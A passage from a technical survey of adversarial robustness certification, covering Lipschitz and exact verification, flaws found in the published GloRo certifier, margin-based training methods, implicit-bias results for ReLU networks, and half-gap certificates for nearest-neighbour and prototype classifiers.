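Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing remain the two leading defences against l2 attacks, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

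### Exact verification and relaxed bounds

A verifier can in principle find the exact margin of a ReLU network, because fixing which ReLUs are active (positive input) and which are inactive makes the network a linear function. The small network above has two ReLUs and so four combinations, but one is impossible because x cannot be above 0 while x + 1 is below 0. Checking the other three shows that the boundary is at −0.5 and the true margin is 1.5, three times the best certificate from a global constant.

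With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier. It holds even for simple properties, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, and corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into active and inactive cases only when necessary.

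Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can be on or off in about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the algorithm could skip many of them. It proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advice. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could handle, but still tiny compared with image-recognition networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that Reluplex can still take exponential time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks.

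Other verifiers save time by solving a relaxed problem, in which they replace the set of values the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle. If no point in the larger set changes the label, the prediction is safe. If some point does, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that point. The crudest version keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. In the small network, it ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x and certifies a distance of only 0.25.

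Leino and colleagues compared how long methods take to certify the CIFAR-10 test set at an l2 radius of 36/255. A method based on a convex relaxation took 2,515.6 seconds. GloRo took 0.4 seconds, because it computes L once, after training, and then needs only the scores to certify each input.

Relaxation gives stronger guarantees against l-infinity attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained a median l2 certificate of 1.02, which guarantees only 0.036 in l-infinity. They cite a relaxation method that certified over 94% of inputs at a radius of 0.1 with the same architecture. Leino and colleagues likewise found that multiplying layer constants gives loose bounds in l-infinity.

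The hardness result still applies to a network with L = 1. Its certificate is fast to compute because it is only a lower bound on the margin, and finding the exact margin may be as hard as it is for other networks.

### Errors in a published certifier

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the program that issues it can contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the published GloRo code.

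The most damaging bug produced Lipschitz constants that were far too small when some weights were small. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no protection against attacks. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's predictions essentially unchanged. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, they found 8,682 that the code had certified but that had adversarial examples within that radius, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Someone could publish such a network online and mislead anyone who checked it with this code.

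The code also certified inputs at any radius if their scores were all equal. Such inputs have a score margin of zero and should get no certificate. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining flaw was that floating-point arithmetic rounded the constants of networks with very small weights down to zero.

Another problem is that GloRo estimates spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and measures how far the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a norm of 2. Starting from (1, 1), the power method first estimates 1.58, which would make the certified distance 26% too large, and then 1.96. Tsuzuku and colleagues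 had already derived a correction that turns these estimates into an upper bound. With 128 random starting vectors, they put its chance of failure below one in a trillion.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier for fully connected ReLU networks that bounds the norms from above and uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. They proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, but acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain outside the certifier. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in 16-bit arithmetic to save time. Its certificates assume a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, but rounding errors at any step could make the real constant slightly larger.

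## Does training a deep network for margin make it robust?

Lipschitz training enlarges a certificate, which is a lower bound on the adversarial margin. Other methods try to enlarge the margin itself, using an estimate because they can't compute it for a deep network. The resulting networks resist attacks better, though this isn't guaranteed. Ordinary gradient descent also tends to find large margins, even when training doesn't explicitly aim for them. In a linear classifier these are adversarial margins, but in a deep network they are a different kind of margin, and a network that maximises them can be easy to attack.

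### A first-order estimate of the distance

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, adapted the linear distance formula to deep networks. Let g(x) be the predicted class's score minus a rival's. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

where the gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast g changes with each coordinate of the input. If this approximation were exact, the attacker would face a linear classifier with weights ∇g(x), and the shortest change that produces a tie would have length

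estimated distance = |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖*

The margin estimate is the difference between two scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. It is exact for a linear classifier because the gradients are the same everywhere.

The training loss penalises each example whose estimated distance is less than a target γ. Misclassified examples are given a negative distance, so their penalty is larger than γ. Elsayed and colleagues show that for a linear classifier their formulation coincides with the support vector machine. They also apply the penalty at hidden layers, measuring distance in each layer's features.

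The estimate can be too large or too small when the boundary is curved. Suppose class A lies outside the unit circle and class B inside it, and the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is positive for class A. At distance r from the centre, the gradient has length 2r.

| Input | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.75/1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.99/0.2 = 4.95 | 0.9 |

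The errors arise because the score's slope changes between the input and the boundary. If the score were √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1, the boundary would be the same circle, but the slope would be 1 everywhere except at the centre, and all three estimates would be exact. The estimate is worst where the score is flat. At x = 1, the two-ReLU network from the Lipschitz examples has a score of 0.5 and a slope of zero, so the estimated distance is infinite, while the true margin is 1.5.

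Elsayed and colleagues made a further approximation to save memory by treating the denominator as a constant when they calculated the weight updates. Each update is therefore chosen to raise the score difference without accounting for changes in the slope. This matters because scaling up all the scores raises the difference but doesn't move the boundary.

Networks trained for margin still did better than ordinary ones in the paper's tests. On ImageNet, 44% of their predictions survived a single-step gradient attack of size 0.1, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, accuracy was 90% instead of 67% under attacks built against a different network. The method also raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4% when 80% of the MNIST training labels were wrong. However, the attacks were the simple gradient-sign method and its repeated version, both weaker than AutoAttack. Penalising short distances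 at every layer also made networks more robust than penalising them at the input alone, so the estimate of input distance can't fully explain the robustness.

### Differentiating through an attack

*Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) replaces the single estimate with DeepFool, an attack that applies the same formula repeatedly. DeepFool moves the input by the estimated change, recomputes the gradient there and repeats until the label flips. In the circle example, an attack from (2, 0) has travelled 0.75 after one step, 0.975 after two and 0.9997 after three, close to the true distance of 1. From (0.5, 0), the first step overshoots the boundary, so the attack stops after travelling 0.75, which is still longer than the true distance.

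The network's weights affect the length of the final change through every score and gradient computed along the way. Adversarial margin maximization (AMM) differentiates through the whole calculation, including the gradients, to find weight updates that lengthen the change. With a small fully connected network on MNIST, AMM reduced the test error from 1.79% to 0.90%. When Yan and colleagues treated the gradients as constants, as Elsayed and colleagues had done, the error was 1.46%. Elsayed and colleagues had found that this choice made little difference on MNIST, but they used a different network and loss. Differentiating through the attack makes each pass through the training data take 6 to 14 times as long as usual and use 2 to 4 times the memory.

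A method like this must also specify which margins to enlarge. Yan and colleagues show why the average is a poor choice, even for a linear classifier. They place one class in a thin vertical strip at x₁ = −1, with x₂ between −4 and 2, and the other at x₁ = 1, with x₂ between −2 and 4. The line x₁ = 0 separates the classes with a margin of about 1. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0 misclassifies about a sixth of the points, but its average distance is larger, 1.41, even when distances to misclassified points count as negative, because the large distances to points far from the line outweigh the errors.

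AMM therefore concentrates on the smallest margins in each batch of training examples. If it used the smallest margin in the whole training set, a linear model on separable data would become a support vector machine. The table shows AMM's effect on three networks, with l2 margins estimated by DeepFool on test images.

| Data | Network | Test error, ordinary → AMM | Estimated margin, ordinary → AMM |
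|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 1.79% → 0.90% | 0.76 → 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 5.96% → 5.75% | 0.16 → 0.32 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.85% → 23.54% | 0.82 → 1.74 |

The margins roughly doubled, while accuracy improved only slightly on the harder datasets. The distances are only upper bounds, and they come from the same attack that AMM trained against.

Yan and colleagues cared mainly about accuracy on new, unaltered images. They cite a theorem by Xu and Mannor that bounds the gap between training and test error when every training example has a margin above some γ. The bound depends on the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover the input space. The theorem gives a reason to enlarge the smallest margin, but like the earlier argument for support vector machines, it requires far more examples than real training sets contain.

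### Training at the nearest boundary point

In *MMA Training* (short for max-margin adversarial training), Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed how to enlarge margins without differentiating through the attack. Let δ* be the shortest change that flips the label of x. At x + δ*, the true class and a rival are tied. If a small weight update raises the true class's lead at that point, the network classifies the point correctly and the boundary moves away from x. They proved that such an update increases the margin, both for smooth losses and for ReLU networks, provided there is only one shortest change.

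To approximate δ*, MMA first runs projected gradient descent at a starting radius. It then searches along the direction of that change for the point where the predicted label changes. If that point is closer than a chosen limit, d_max, the network trains on it with the correct label. For misclassified examples, MMA uses the ordinary loss. Ding and colleagues also had to add some ordinary loss on all the unaltered examples, because otherwise the loss became so flat around them that δ* was hard to find with the attack.

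Each example has its own δ*, so MMA trains each one at a different radius. Standard adversarial training uses one radius for all examples, and Ding and colleagues worked out how this affects the margins.

### What a fixed radius does to the margin

Adversarial training is meant to raise the true class's worst lead within a radius ε of the input, which is its smallest lead over any other class at any point within that radius. Suppose ε = 1 and two training inputs have margins of 2 and 0.5. The table gives each input's worst lead within distance t, before and after a weight update.

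| Input | Worst lead within distance t | Worst lead within radius 1 | Distance at which the lead falls to its old radius-1 value | Adversarial margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin above ε, before | 2 − t | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After | 3 − 1.8t | 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| Margin below ε, before | 0.5 − t | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After | 0.1 − 0.4t | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Both updates do what adversarial training asks for, since they raise the worst lead within radius 1. Both also shrink the margin.

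When the margin is larger than ε, the damage is limited because the lead must fall to 1 before it can fall to zero. The distance at which it reaches 1 is therefore a lower bound on the margin, and the update raises this bound from 1 to 1.11. When the margin is smaller than ε, the lead passes zero before it reaches −0.5, so the distance at which it reaches −0.5 is an upper bound on the margin. Raising this bound from 1 to 1.5 guarantees nothing about the margin. The distance that the update raises is the margin itself only when ε equals the margin, and only in that case must the update enlarge the margin.

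A linear classifier can produce every line in this table, with ‖w‖* as the slope. The problem therefore comes from using a fixed radius and isn't specific to deep networks.

Ding and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks against l2 attacks, one with adversarial training at a radius of 2.5 and the other with MMA training, and estimated the margins of 500 training images. The margin was below 0.05 for 37.8% of the images after adversarial training and 20.4% after MMA training. Adversarial training had enlarged many margins that were already large and left many others close to zero.

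The next table shows their results for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Training method | Accuracy | Under attack at 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Adversarial, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
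| Adversarial, ε growing to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

Adversarial training at a fixed radius of 24/255 failed, leaving the network little better than guessing among ten classes. Training succeeded when the radius grew gradually from zero, which made it less likely to exceed the margins early on. MMA was much less sensitive to its setting, d_max. Even with d_max at an unrealistic 32/255, the network stayed accurate and was more robust to attacks of radius 16/255 than a network adversarially trained at 8/255. But TRADES clearly beat MMA against attacks of radius 8/255, which most researchers now report. MMA's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the attacker's radius in advance.

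AMM improved accuracy on unaltered images, while MMA reduced it. Yan and colleagues note that MMA's best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 89.4%, against about 95.8% for ordinary training, and they attribute the drop to its use of the average margin. The example with the two strips makes this plausible, but AMM and MMA also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the average margin is the cause.

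### Empirical robust accuracy today

These results are now far behind the best ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The most robust network classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added to an already robust network to suppress small deviations of the internal features from their average. On a network of the same architecture, MeanSparse raised accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack from 76.36% to 78.21%.

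Most of the progress has come from larger networks and more training data. Brau and colleagues describe an adversarially trained network that reaches 74% after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to such networks levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

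Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate, 5.9 points above the most robust network. Some of that gap reflects differences in architecture. On average, the defended networks were 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

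These accuracies under attack are not guarantees. Adversarial training uses an attack that only approximates the worst case, so, as Brau and colleagues note, it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That loss can be large even when the bound is small.

### When ordinary training finds large margins

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss finds the support vector machine's direction if the data are linearly separable, even though ordinary classification losses like this one have no explicit distance term. This is the no-attacker case of Feng and Paudice's result for adversarial training.

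The reason is the shape of the loss. Once every example is on the correct side, gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the weights larger. An example with score s then has a loss of about e⁻ˢ. If two examples have scores of 1 and 2 and the weights grow tenfold, their losses become about e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰, so the example nearer the boundary influences the next update about 22,000 times as strongly. In the long run only the nearest examples matter, and they determine the maximum-margin hyperplane. However, Elsayed and colleagues point out that the proof covers only linear models.

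Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, extended the idea to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. One example is a two-layer ReLU network with no output bias, where doubling all the weights and biases quadruples the output.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate the result for two classes, with labels y = ±1. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If it makes the logistic loss small enough to classify every training example correctly, then the parameter vector θ converges in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

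minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y × score(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

This has the same form as the support vector machine problem, although the solution need not be a true minimum, even locally. In a linear classifier without a constant, ‖θ‖ is the length of w, which is also the slope of the score, so minimising it maximises the distance to the boundary. In a network, however, ‖θ‖ measures the total size of the parameters, not the slope of the score.

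The two are still related. In a two-layer ReLU network, a unit with input weights w and output weight v contributes at most |v|‖w‖₂ to the slope, and this is never more than (v² + ‖w‖₂²)/2. Adding up the units gives a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖θ‖²/2. Every training input has a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so

l2 adversarial margin ≥ 2/‖θ‖²

Minimising ‖θ‖ therefore maximises a certificate. Unfortunately, the certificate can be so loose that it favours the less robust of two networks.

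### A large parameter margin and a small adversarial margin

Suppose a training set has 2,500 inputs with 10,000 coordinates each. The first input has 100 in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the second has 100 in its second coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and so on. Half belong to class A and half to class B. Any two inputs are about 141 apart, which is easily far enough for a robust classifier to exist.

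One network has only two ReLUs. The first sums the 1,250 coordinates that belong to class A's inputs and multiplies the sum by 0.01. The second does the same for class B, and the score is the first output minus the second. Every class A input scores 1 and every class B input scores −1. An attacker can bring a class A input to a tie by lowering each of class A's coordinates by 0.04 and raising each of class B's by 0.04. This change has an l2 length of only 2, but it lowers the first ReLU's output by 0.5 and raises the second's by 0.5.

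The other network follows a construction by Vardi and colleagues, with one ReLU for each training input. Each ReLU multiplies the special coordinate of its training input by 0.02 and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 for that input and 0 for all the others. An attacker must now lower the special coordinate from 100 to 50 to produce a tie.

| Network | ‖θ‖² | Certificate, 2/‖θ‖² | True l2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
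| Two shared ReLUs | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| One ReLU per input | 5,001 | 0.0004 | 50 |

(For the first network, the table spreads the weights evenly between the two layers, which makes ‖θ‖ as small as possible without changing the scores.)

The network with two shared ReLUs minimizes ‖θ‖ among two-layer ReLU networks without biases that meet the constraints. Its margin on these inputs is 2, the same as that of a linear support vector machine. No linear classifier can do better, but a network can do 25 times better. A 1-NN classifier has a larger margin still, 70.7, which is half the distance between two inputs.

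Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens beyond a single example. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with biases, and nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Each class must make up a fixed share of the data, and the number of training examples, m, must be small compared with d. Then every network that satisfies the first-order conditions has adversarial changes of length at most a constant times √(d/m), although some network withstands changes up to a length proportional to √d.

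The same change, up to its sign, works for every training input. Its direction is the sum of class A's inputs minus the sum of class B's, so it depends on the data and not on the particular network. This matches observations that one change can fool a deep network on many images and that attacks on one network often work on another.

The theorem covers only training inputs, and its limit on m rules out most real datasets. In experiments, however, the same small change flipped nearly all the labels even when there were many more examples than coordinates. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data that form clusters. The cluster centres must be nearly at right angles, but each cluster may contain any number of examples. Given as many training examples as clusters, up to logarithmic factors, gradient flow finds a network that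 classifies new inputs well. But an attacker can flip its predictions on new inputs with changes much smaller than √d, even though another two-layer network would withstand changes of order √d. Good accuracy on new data therefore does not show that a network has a large adversarial margin.

### Feature averaging

The network with two shared ReLUs is fragile because each ReLU responds to an average of many inputs. In *Feature Averaging*, Binghui Li and colleagues (2025) proved that when the data form clusters with centres at right angles, gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network produces units whose weights are averages of the cluster centres. If each training example is also labelled with its cluster, the network can learn the centres separately and yield a robust two-class classifier.

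Changing the activation function may help too. Hancheng Min and René Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, considered data like those of Frei and colleagues. They raised the ReLU's output to a power and rescaled it so that it stays proportional to the size of the unit's weights. They proved that a network with a separate unit for each cluster is then robust, and they conjectured that gradient flow converges to such a network. Their proofs about training cover only the early phase, when the units' weights align with the data.

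The example above shows why raising the responses to a power could make a difference. For weights of the same length, a ReLU dedicated to one input responds to it about 35 times as strongly as a shared ReLU does. But a shared ReLU responds to 1,250 inputs, so sharing needs smaller weights overall. If the network cubes each response and rescales it in this way, the ratio between the two responses grows to about 44,000. This outweighs the benefit of sharing, so minimising the size of the weights then favours separate ReLUs.

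## Does the deep-network certificate hold for nearest neighbours?

The Lipschitz certificate also holds for 1-NN, and the proof is shorter than for a network. The certificate relies on a limit on how fast the scores behind a label can change, and 1-NN has such scores too. Wang and colleagues call k-NN "a discrete step function", but that doesn't rule out a certificate, because a deep network's label also jumps from "cat" to "dog" at the boundary.

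### Distances as scores

Let each class's score be minus the distance from the input to the nearest training example of that class. The highest-scoring class is then the one that 1-NN predicts. Suppose that the input x moves by δ, and that z was the nearest example of some class before the move. By the triangle inequality,

‖x + δ − z‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖δ‖

so the distance to that class grows by at most ‖δ‖. (Another example of the class may now be nearer than z, but that only makes the distance smaller.) The same argument in reverse, from x + δ back to x, shows that the distance can't shrink by more than ‖δ‖ either. Each class's score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whatever the training data.

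A move of length r can lower the distance to another class by r and raise the distance to the input's own class by r, so the distance gap shrinks by at most 2r. For a correctly classified input,

adversarial margin ≥ distance gap / 2

If an input is 1 away from the nearest example of its own class and 3 away from the nearest example of any other class, the certified radius is 1. This is because after any move shorter than 1, its own class is less than 2 away and every other class is more than 2 away. With two classes, the general theorem for networks gives the same radius. It divides the gap between the two scores, here 2, by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the score vector. That constant is also √2, so the radius is 2 / (√2 × √2) = 1.

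The proof doesn't use gradients, but the distance to a class has a gradient at most points, and attackers can follow it. Voráček and Hein ran AutoAttack on nearest-prototype classifiers by using the negative distance to each class as the raw score a network would output.

The half-gap can equal the margin or be much smaller. An input might lie at 0 on a line, with an example of another class at 3. If the example of its own class is at −1, the label changes at 1, where the certificate ends. If that example is at +1 instead, the distances are still 1 and 3, so the certificate still ends at 1, but the label changes only at 2.

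The distances must not be squared, because squared distances violate the triangle inequality. In this example the squares are 1 and 9, and half their difference is 4, which is larger than the true margin in both cases.

### Voting among k neighbours

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and k is odd, so a class needs m = (k + 1)/2 votes to win. Class A wins exactly when its m-th nearest example is closer to the input than B's m-th nearest example. In that case, at most m − 1 examples of B are as close as A's m-th, so A's m nearest examples are all among the k nearest overall.

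The distance to a class's m-th nearest example also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If m examples lie within D of the input, they all lie within D + r after the input moves a distance r. Half the difference between the two classes' m-th distances is therefore a certificate for k-NN.

Suppose the nearest examples of class A are at distances 1, 2 and 2.5, and those of class B are at 1.5 and 6. For 1-NN the certificate is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. For 3-NN it is (6 − 2)/2 = 2, because a single example of class B can't outvote two of class A.

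*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a different certificate for k-NN. For ordinary distances, it is half the difference between the distances to the k-th and (k+1)-th nearest examples, whatever their classes. A shorter move can't change which k examples are nearest, so it can't change the vote. In the example this gives (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25 for 3-NN. The certificate is small because it also rules out swapping one class A example for another, which would not affect the result. With two classes it is never larger than the certificate from the m-th distances, but it works unchanged for any number of classes.

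With three or more classes, comparing the distances to the m-th nearest example of each class, two classes at a time, can give a radius that is too large. For example, suppose the input is at 0 on a line, with class A examples at −1 and −2, class B at 4 and 9, and class C at 5 and 10. For 3-NN, the second-nearest examples of the three classes are at distances 2, 9 and 10, which suggests a radius of 3.5. But an input at 1.6 has one example of each class among its three nearest, so it is classified as B if ties go to the class of the nearest example.

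Pooling all the classes other than A fixes this. The second-nearest example outside class A is at distance 5, so the radius is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, and the label changes just beyond it. Within this radius, A keeps an absolute majority. Wang and colleagues pool the classes in the same way. They point out that with more than two classes, an attack must break the majority to succeed, but breaking it may not be enough. The pooled certificate can therefore understate the true radius, and it gives no guarantee for a class that wins with three votes out of seven.

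In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) used 75 neighbours in their main defence but certified only a 1-NN version.

### The certificate before adversarial examples

In their 2002 work on prototypes, Crammer and colleagues published a method that computes a lower bound on a nearest-neighbour classifier's margin, though *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) reports finding no earlier method that does this.

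They defined two margins. The sample margin, another name for the adversarial margin, is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The hypothesis margin, named after the learning-theory term for a candidate classifier, is how far all the prototypes can move, each in its own direction, without changing the input's label. The most damaging move takes the nearest prototype of the input's class directly away from the input and the nearest prototype of another class directly toward it. The two distances become equal when each prototype has moved by half the distance gap, so the hypothesis margin is the half-gap.

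This also explains why the half-gap is a lower bound. Moving the input by δ changes its distances to the prototypes just as moving every prototype by −δ would, so an attacker can in effect only shift the prototypes together, while the hypothesis margin allows each to move separately. With the input at 0 and prototypes at 1 and 3, moving each prototype by 1 can bring both to 2, but a joint shift must have length 2 to produce a tie. Khan and colleagues at one point equate the hypothesis margin with the distance to the boundary, but in this example it is half that distance.

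Crammer and colleagues chose the hypothesis margin for convenience. They considered the sample margin hard to compute and numerically unstable, since a small change in the prototypes can alter it dramatically.

von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, connected 1-NN to Lipschitz functions directly. They wanted a version of the support vector machine for data that come with distances but not necessarily coordinates, such as strings compared by edit distance. With labels y = ±1, their classifier solves this problem:

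minimise the Lipschitz constant of f, subject to y × f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

If f must be linear, the solution is the support vector machine. If f can be any Lipschitz function, one solution is

g(x) = (distance to the nearest negative example − distance to the nearest positive example) / D

where D is the smallest distance between training examples of different classes. The sign of g is the 1-NN label. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/D, and no solution can have a smaller one, because f must change by at least 2 between two examples that are D apart.

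Von Luxburg and Bousquet pointed out that the distance from any training example to the boundary is at least one over the Lipschitz constant, here D/2. At other inputs, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of |g(x)| divided by 2/D, which is half the distance gap. So 1-NN and the support vector machine solve the same problem with different restrictions on f, although they warn that allowing every Lipschitz function may lead to overfitting. The certificate depends little on smoothness, since their result also applies to a space of strings, which has no gradients.

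### Training prototypes for a larger half-gap

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved that the half-gap is a valid certificate against attacks for any distance based on a seminorm, provided that the same seminorm measures the attacker's change. A seminorm is like a norm except that it can give a nonzero vector a length of zero. One example is the absolute value of the first coordinate, which ignores all the others. Voráček and Hein later dropped the requirement that lengths scale with the vector, so the theorem also covers distances between objects that are not vectors.

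To train the prototypes, Saralajew and colleagues used generalised learning vector quantization (GLVQ). If d⁺ is the distance from a training input to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, GLVQ minimises the average of

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

They also tried max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε), which is zero once the certificate reaches a chosen radius ε. For d⁺ = 1 and d⁻ = 3, the GLVQ loss is −0.5, while this loss is 1 at ε = 1.5. Models trained with the GLVQ loss often had more certified MNIST images at almost every radius, even though that loss has no target radius. Voráček and Hein object that the GLVQ loss doesn't directly measure robustness. For example, distances of 10 and 30 give the same loss as 1 and 3, but a certificate ten times as large.

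A variant called GTLVQ replaces each prototype with a flat subspace, which can represent many variations of a digit. The certificate still holds, because the distance to a set has a Lipschitz constant of 1 even if the set is infinite. The table shows results for both methods when the classifier's distance and the attack use the same norm.

| Data | Norm and radius | Model | Accuracy | Certified | Under attack |
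|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.1 | GLVQ | 96.3% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | GLVQ | 96.3% | 79.4% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | GLVQ | 40.7% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| MNIST | l2, 1.58 | GLVQ | 95.8% | 34.4% | 67.6% |
| MNIST | l2, 1.58 | GTLVQ | 97.1% | 44.7% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | GLVQ | 48.6% | 38.1% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | GTLVQ | 59.5% | 44.0% | 51.0% |

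On MNIST, GTLVQ certified about as many images as a network trained with a convex relaxation (44.5%), and its ordinary accuracy was nine points higher. On CIFAR-10, distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows, and LipNeXt now certifies 73.2% at the same l2 radius. Prototypes did better on tabular data. On a dataset for detecting non-coding RNA, GLVQ with eight prototypes per class had a certified robust error of 21.4%, matching the best boosted decision trees in the comparison.

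The training loss had a large effect on robustness. Saralajew and colleagues also tested robust soft learning vector quantization, which converts squared distances into class probabilities and trains with the usual loss for neural networks. On MNIST its error was 1.7% without an attack, but an l2 attack of radius 1.58 raised this to 84.3%. The same attack raised GLVQ's error from 4.2% to 32.4%.

### How close is the half-gap to the margin?

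In the l-infinity rows, the certified accuracy is close to the accuracy under attack, but in the l2 results for MNIST, the two differ by about 30 points. Voráček and Hein computed the exact robust accuracy of the l2 GLVQ model as 67.1%. The attack had therefore found nearly every vulnerable image, while the half-gap had certified only about half of the robust ones.

An example in the plane shows how the half-gap can be so small. Suppose class A's prototype is at (−1, 0) and class B's is at (1, 0), so the boundary is the vertical axis. The input (−1, 3) is at distance 1 from the boundary. Its distances to the prototypes are 3 and 3.61, so the half-gap is only 0.30. Moving the input to (−1, 10) leaves the margin at 1 but reduces the half-gap to 0.10. Any difference from the input that both prototypes share increases both distances and narrows the gap between them, but doesn't bring the boundary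 closer. On an MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein found a mean half-gap of 0.39 and a mean l2 margin of 1.99.

Saralajew and colleagues call the half-gap a tight bound only in the sense that it equals the margin for some inputs. With one prototype per class, the two are equal when the input is itself a prototype, because the boundary then lies halfway to the nearest other prototype.

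### Speed, and rejecting suspicious inputs

The advantage of the half-gap is speed, because the certificate takes only one calculation beyond the distances the classifier already computes for a prediction. Saralajew and colleagues compared this with randomised smoothing, which took 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. GLVQ could certify the whole test set of 10,000 images in that time. They describe their certificate as the first computable in reasonable time, but the 2018 Lipschitz certificate for networks also needs only the scores once L is known.

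A fast certificate also makes it practical to screen inputs as they arrive. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε. If the input that arrives has a half-gap larger than ε, the classifier would have given the original the same label. Rejecting all other inputs therefore catches every successful attack of this size, though not larger attacks or ordinary mistakes. On MNIST, with l-infinity distance, this would reject about 6% of unaltered images at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.3.

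### When the attacker uses a different norm

The half-gap limits the attacker's change as measured by the classifier's own distance. To obtain a radius in another threat norm, one needs a number c such that a change of size r in that norm never moves the input by more than c × r in the classifier's distance. The certified radius is then the half-gap divided by c. For inputs with d coordinates, c is as follows:

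| Classifier's distance | l1 attacker | l2 attacker | l-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | √d | d |
| l2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| l-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Saralajew and colleagues derive this rule for prototypes, and *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) derives the l2 row for 1-NN. Gaps tend to be smaller in l-infinity than in l2 because l-infinity distances are never larger and are often much smaller, so the l-infinity row may not be the most favourable, even though it looks that way.

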